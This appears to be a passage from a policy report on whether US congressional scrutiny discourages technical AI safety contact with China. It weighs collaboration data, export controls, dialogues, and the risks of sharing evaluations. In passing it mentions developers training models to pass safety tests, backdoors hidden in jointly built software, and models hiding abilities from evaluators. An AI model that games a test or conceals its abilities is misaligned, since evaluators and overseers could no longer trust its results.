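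Growth at home does not fully explain the drop. It should lower the share of papers written with every foreign country, but Scientific American reports that the drop up to 2023 was mainly in papers with American researchers. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) also links a fall in international machine-learning papers between 2020 and 2024 to less work between China and the United States. Both patterns fit political pressure from Washington or Beijing. But Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, looked at three decades of papers and found that American and Chinese AI research had long been moving apart, in both collaboration and citations.

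Figures for AI safety alone are scarce. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the country whose researchers most often co-wrote AI safety papers with Americans, and that it kept that position. The paper leaves out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so its series ends just before the Select Committee began work and cannot show whether scrutiny has reduced joint safety papers.

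### What AI researchers say

The closest thing to direct testimony comes from AI academics whom The Wire China interviewed in April 2026. "The chilling effect is real," said Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, who added that people worried about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. He had seen "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries. This personal impression is too bleak, since Knight counted 141 joint papers at a single conference.

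An anonymous professor at a leading public university said "everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side". All his research is public, but he is very careful with Chinese colleagues because he fears unwanted scrutiny. In their published remarks, neither man mentions Congress or AI safety. The article also lists visa restrictions and the legacy of the China Initiative as obstacles.

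No CAISI official, safety researcher at an AI company or organiser of US–China dialogues appears to have said publicly that congressional pressure made them cancel or change contact with a Chinese AI safety body. The claim that congressional scrutiny reduces technical contact is therefore inferred from other fields and other kinds of pressure. People who avoid contact because they fear publicity would be unlikely to announce it, so the lack of such statements is only weak evidence that scrutiny has no effect, though it doesn't support the claim that scrutiny deters contact.

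### Other reasons for the lack of contact

Export controls and sanctions could produce the same caution even without scrutiny from the Select Committee. In May 2025 the Commerce Department dropped the Biden administration's planned worldwide rules on AI exports and issued new guidance for industry the same day. Senior officials also wanted much higher penalties for violations, especially those involving China, according to Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused*. A company lawyer who read that guidance might advise against a technical meeting with Chinese engineers.

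Commercial secrecy would also stop many exchanges. An AI company with a good way to detect misuse may not want to explain it to any competitor, American or Chinese. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI describe give them another reason to keep the details of their safeguards from Chinese developers. Visa rules also prevent people from meeting. The professor at the public university finds it very hard to attract any applicant from Tsinghua or Peking University, though some students may prefer to stay in China.

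Beijing is also cautious about contact. In July 2026, members of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made their first such trip to China in seven years. They met officials and think-tank experts, but leading technology companies would not meet them, which Mike Kuiken, the commission's vice-chairman, called "itself a data point" (Razdan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*). Analysts told Razdan that Beijing was becoming more selective about whom foreigners could meet.

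Congressional scrutiny may have contributed to this refusal. The commission had published a paper in March on the dangers of China's open models, and it was gathering material for its annual report to Congress. The visit also coincided with American accusations that Moonshot had misused Anthropic's models. A Chinese company had little to gain from such a meeting, so the refusal does not show how one would answer an invitation from safety researchers.

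Chinese scientists also face a chilling effect. After the NeurIPS dispute, the China Association for Science and Technology withdrew funding for scientists to attend the conference and said it would not count NeurIPS papers as academic achievements. It kept to this position after the organisers apologised. A Chinese scientist who has helped run NeurIPS told The Wire China that many colleagues would not submit papers because they feared this would look "politically incorrect" at home.

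Beijing has also broken off official contact over unrelated disputes. Kimmel recalls in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. But prominent Chinese figures have asked for more dialogue on AI. *China-US launch AI dialogue* reports that Fu Ying, one of CnAISDA's leaders, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, and that a scholar at a Chinese state academy called in January for official talks to resume.

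Comparing groups of researchers could help separate these causes. If Congress is the main deterrent, university scientists with federal grants should have withdrawn from contact more than those with private funding, especially after an inquiry into their own university. If export controls matter more, both groups should avoid sharing unpublished software but still discuss published papers. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for AI safety.

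### Contacts that continued

Some Americans have kept meeting Chinese safety specialists despite the scrutiny. In October 2026, a delegation from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety group, visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed technical staff on China's approach to AI safety. The delegation also met technology companies in New York and Washington and attended a private AI conference in Berkeley, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026). Google DeepMind has joined discussions that Concordia hosted.

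OpenAI had supplied much of the Select Committee's case against DeepSeek, so it knew of the committee's interest in Chinese AI, but it still let Concordia in. Kwan Yee Ng, who runs Concordia's international work, said American researchers wanted to know whether China would slow AI development if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies took the risks. Those are questions about policy and attitudes, and Maxwell does not describe any exchange of test questions or software.

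Unofficial dialogues have also continued. Kimmel reports that Concordia counts 12 between China and Western countries. One series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, has brought leading scientists together five times since October 2023, in Ditchley Park, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. In January 2026, American and Chinese experts updated a joint glossary of AI terms in national security.

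None of the five dialogues took place in the United States, perhaps because of visas, because the organisers wanted to avoid American politics, or because they had willing hosts elsewhere. The number of meetings is also a poor measure of technical contact, because most participants in unofficial AI dialogues in recent years have come from foreign policy or the military, with few technical experts, according to China-US Focus.

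These contacts show that scrutiny has not deterred everyone. It is unclear whether there would have been more contact without it, because quietly declined invitations, unlike visits, don't make the news.

### The case for caution

Some of the contact that scrutiny deters may be worth deterring. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that a test of a model's hacking ability could also help train that ability. A good hacking test contains realistic targets and a program that checks whether the model broke in. A developer can let a model attack the targets thousands of times and reinforce the attempts that the program marks as successful, so a better test is also more useful for training.

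Sharing test methods can reveal other sensitive information. A developer who has a safety test's questions can train a model to pass without making it any safer. Someone who knows what the testers look for can work out what they would miss. A test of whether a model will help with biological or nuclear weapons has to include some knowledge of what makes such weapons work, which is why governments keep the best of these tests secret.

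Bucknall and colleagues add that when rivals build software together, each has a chance to hide backdoors in it. They also note that some safety techniques make models more capable. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce answers that score better. This can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model more useful. RAND points out that the method would work just as well for teaching a model Communist Party ideology.

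RAND extends the argument by comparing safety methods to seat belts and brakes, which let people drive faster. If American methods made Chinese models more reliable, China's armed forces might trust the models with more dangerous jobs. For a similar reason, American officials once refused to give Pakistan technology that prevents unauthorised nuclear launches, fearing that a country with better control over its weapons would keep more of them ready to fire.

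At a Select Committee hearing in June 2026, David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, listed academic collaboration among the ways China acquires American secrets, alongside cyber espionage and human spies. John Yang of Asian Americans Advancing Justice, a civil rights group, asked for "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer" (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). The two positions are compatible if Congress can identify which exchanges are dangerous.

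Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, thinks specialists can share ways to test for dangerous abilities, which he calls "delicate but doable." He proposes weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. For example, he says Americans should probably want even an adversary to use a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. If direct technical exchange looks too risky, he would settle for discussing general approaches to testing.

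RAND would start with safer subjects, such as incident reporting and risk management, and probably avoid technical matters. The two sides differ mainly over whether anyone can separate a safety method from the ability it measures. This is easy for some tests, such as checking whether a model obeys an order to shut down, which offers little help with hacking. A collection of working cyberattacks, however, is close to being a weapon. Sheehan's percentages are harder to apply to methods between these extremes, because nobody can measure in advance how much a foreign developer will gain from them.

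Refusing contact would also deprive Washington of the insight into Chinese systems that former officials hope to gain from talks. Sheehan adds that the next advance in safety testing might come from a Chinese laboratory.

### Approved topics and safe harbours

Several specialists have tried to list subjects that Americans and Chinese could discuss safely.

| Source | Suitable subjects | Subjects to avoid or handle with care |
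|---|---|---|
| RAND | Incident reporting, risk management, "red lines" for dangerous behaviour | Technical methods that could improve models |
| Bucknall and colleagues | Ways to verify agreements, shared safety protocols | Tests for chemical, biological and nuclear abilities |
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Cyber threats, weapons-related misuse, reliability failures | Export controls, open-source policy, access to American models |
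| Kimmel | Weapons-related misuse, biosecurity controls, non-state actors, nuclear risk | Export controls and censorship |

Kimmel, a former American diplomat, based his list on a poll of seven former US officials and six participants in unofficial dialogues. They rated how useful each of 12 subjects was and how likely official talks were to make progress on it. The former officials gave only two subjects a better than even chance of progress, nuclear risk and using AI to fix flaws in open-source software. The dialogue participants were more hopeful about nearly every subject. The poll is only a rough guide to what experienced people think, because it covered 13 people, mostly from Kimmel's own contacts.

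Kimmel's list includes weapons-related misuse, while Bucknall and colleagues warn about tests for the same risks. Both can be right, because two governments can compare how developers stop a model from helping a terrorist without exchanging the questions they use to check. Approving a subject therefore offers little protection unless the rules also state what people may share about it.

A true safe harbour would go further and protect anyone who met set conditions from being penalised for the contact. No member of Congress or research group appears to have published a proposal for one covering AI safety, or a formal plan for notifying Congress of such contacts in advance. Existing rules and bills contain some of the elements needed, including the general freedom of fundamental research, the waivers in the SIRA Act and the Wolf Amendment's 30-day notice to Congress.

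Congress could build on these by ordering agencies to disregard approved safety exchanges when they award grants. Protecting a scientist from publicity would be harder, because a committee chair could still write a letter about her. Notifying Congress in advance might help government testers, since members who knew about a meeting could not later present it as a secret. But it would also give opponents the participants' names before the meeting. If Congress required notice from private scientists as well, some would skip conversations to avoid the paperwork.

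Political support might do more than any formal rule to protect technical contact. Kimmel argues that public backing from Trump and Xi gives their officials "top-cover" for practical work. That protection could disappear if relations worsened, so a scientist planning a three-year project would want a more durable form of support.

### Sharing a test with the Beijing institute

Suppose an American evaluator has built a test that detects when a model is hiding an ability, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which Zeng Yi heads, wants to add the test to its benchmark. In December 2026, the evaluator would have to make several checks before replying.

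She would first check the Treasury's sanctions list of blocked people and organisations. American law forbids providing services to anyone on it, and NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* explains that even peer review and editing count as services. If the institute were on that list, she could not comment on its draft benchmark. She would then search the Entity List and the Pentagon's lists of military companies and problematic research institutions. She should search for the scientists' names as well as the institute's, because a scientist might have a second post at a listed university. The lists change, so a search from last spring would not be enough.

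The rules for an evaluator who works with a Chinese institution also depend on her funding. A Pentagon grant could limit joint research and require her to disclose the relationship, and the Pentagon might want to approve the work first. An evaluator at a charity with no federal money would face none of those conditions. An evaluator at the White House science office would need a certification under the Wolf Amendment.

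When a researcher shares a test, the export rules that apply depend on which parts she sends, because the parts carry different risks. Bucknall and colleagues note that guidance may ask researchers to consult the Commerce Control List, which sets out the goods, software and technology under export control.

| What she might share | Main concern | Cautious choice |
|---|---|---|
| A published paper describing the method | Very little, since anyone can read it | Send the link |
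| Scores for publicly available models | They might show developers what to improve | Publish them first |
| Unpublished questions | A developer could train a model to pass them | Send a few examples or none |
| Software that runs and marks the test | Export controls, and possible use in training | Ask a specialist lawyer |
| Results for an unreleased American model | The company's secrets and her contract with it | Keep them private |

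She would also need her employer's permission. A university's research security office might ask about Zeng's seat on a national AI committee and the institute's ties to government, and it could refuse even if every search came back clear. Finally, she might consider how her emails would look in a congressional report. No law requires this, and it is the only check that comes purely from political scrutiny.

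If she has no federal grant, the searches find nothing and the paper is already public, she could send Zeng the link the same day. Sharing the marking software might take weeks of legal advice. She could avoid much of that by publishing it, since export controls generally do not cover published work, but then any developer could train against her test, including companies she would never have chosen to share it with.
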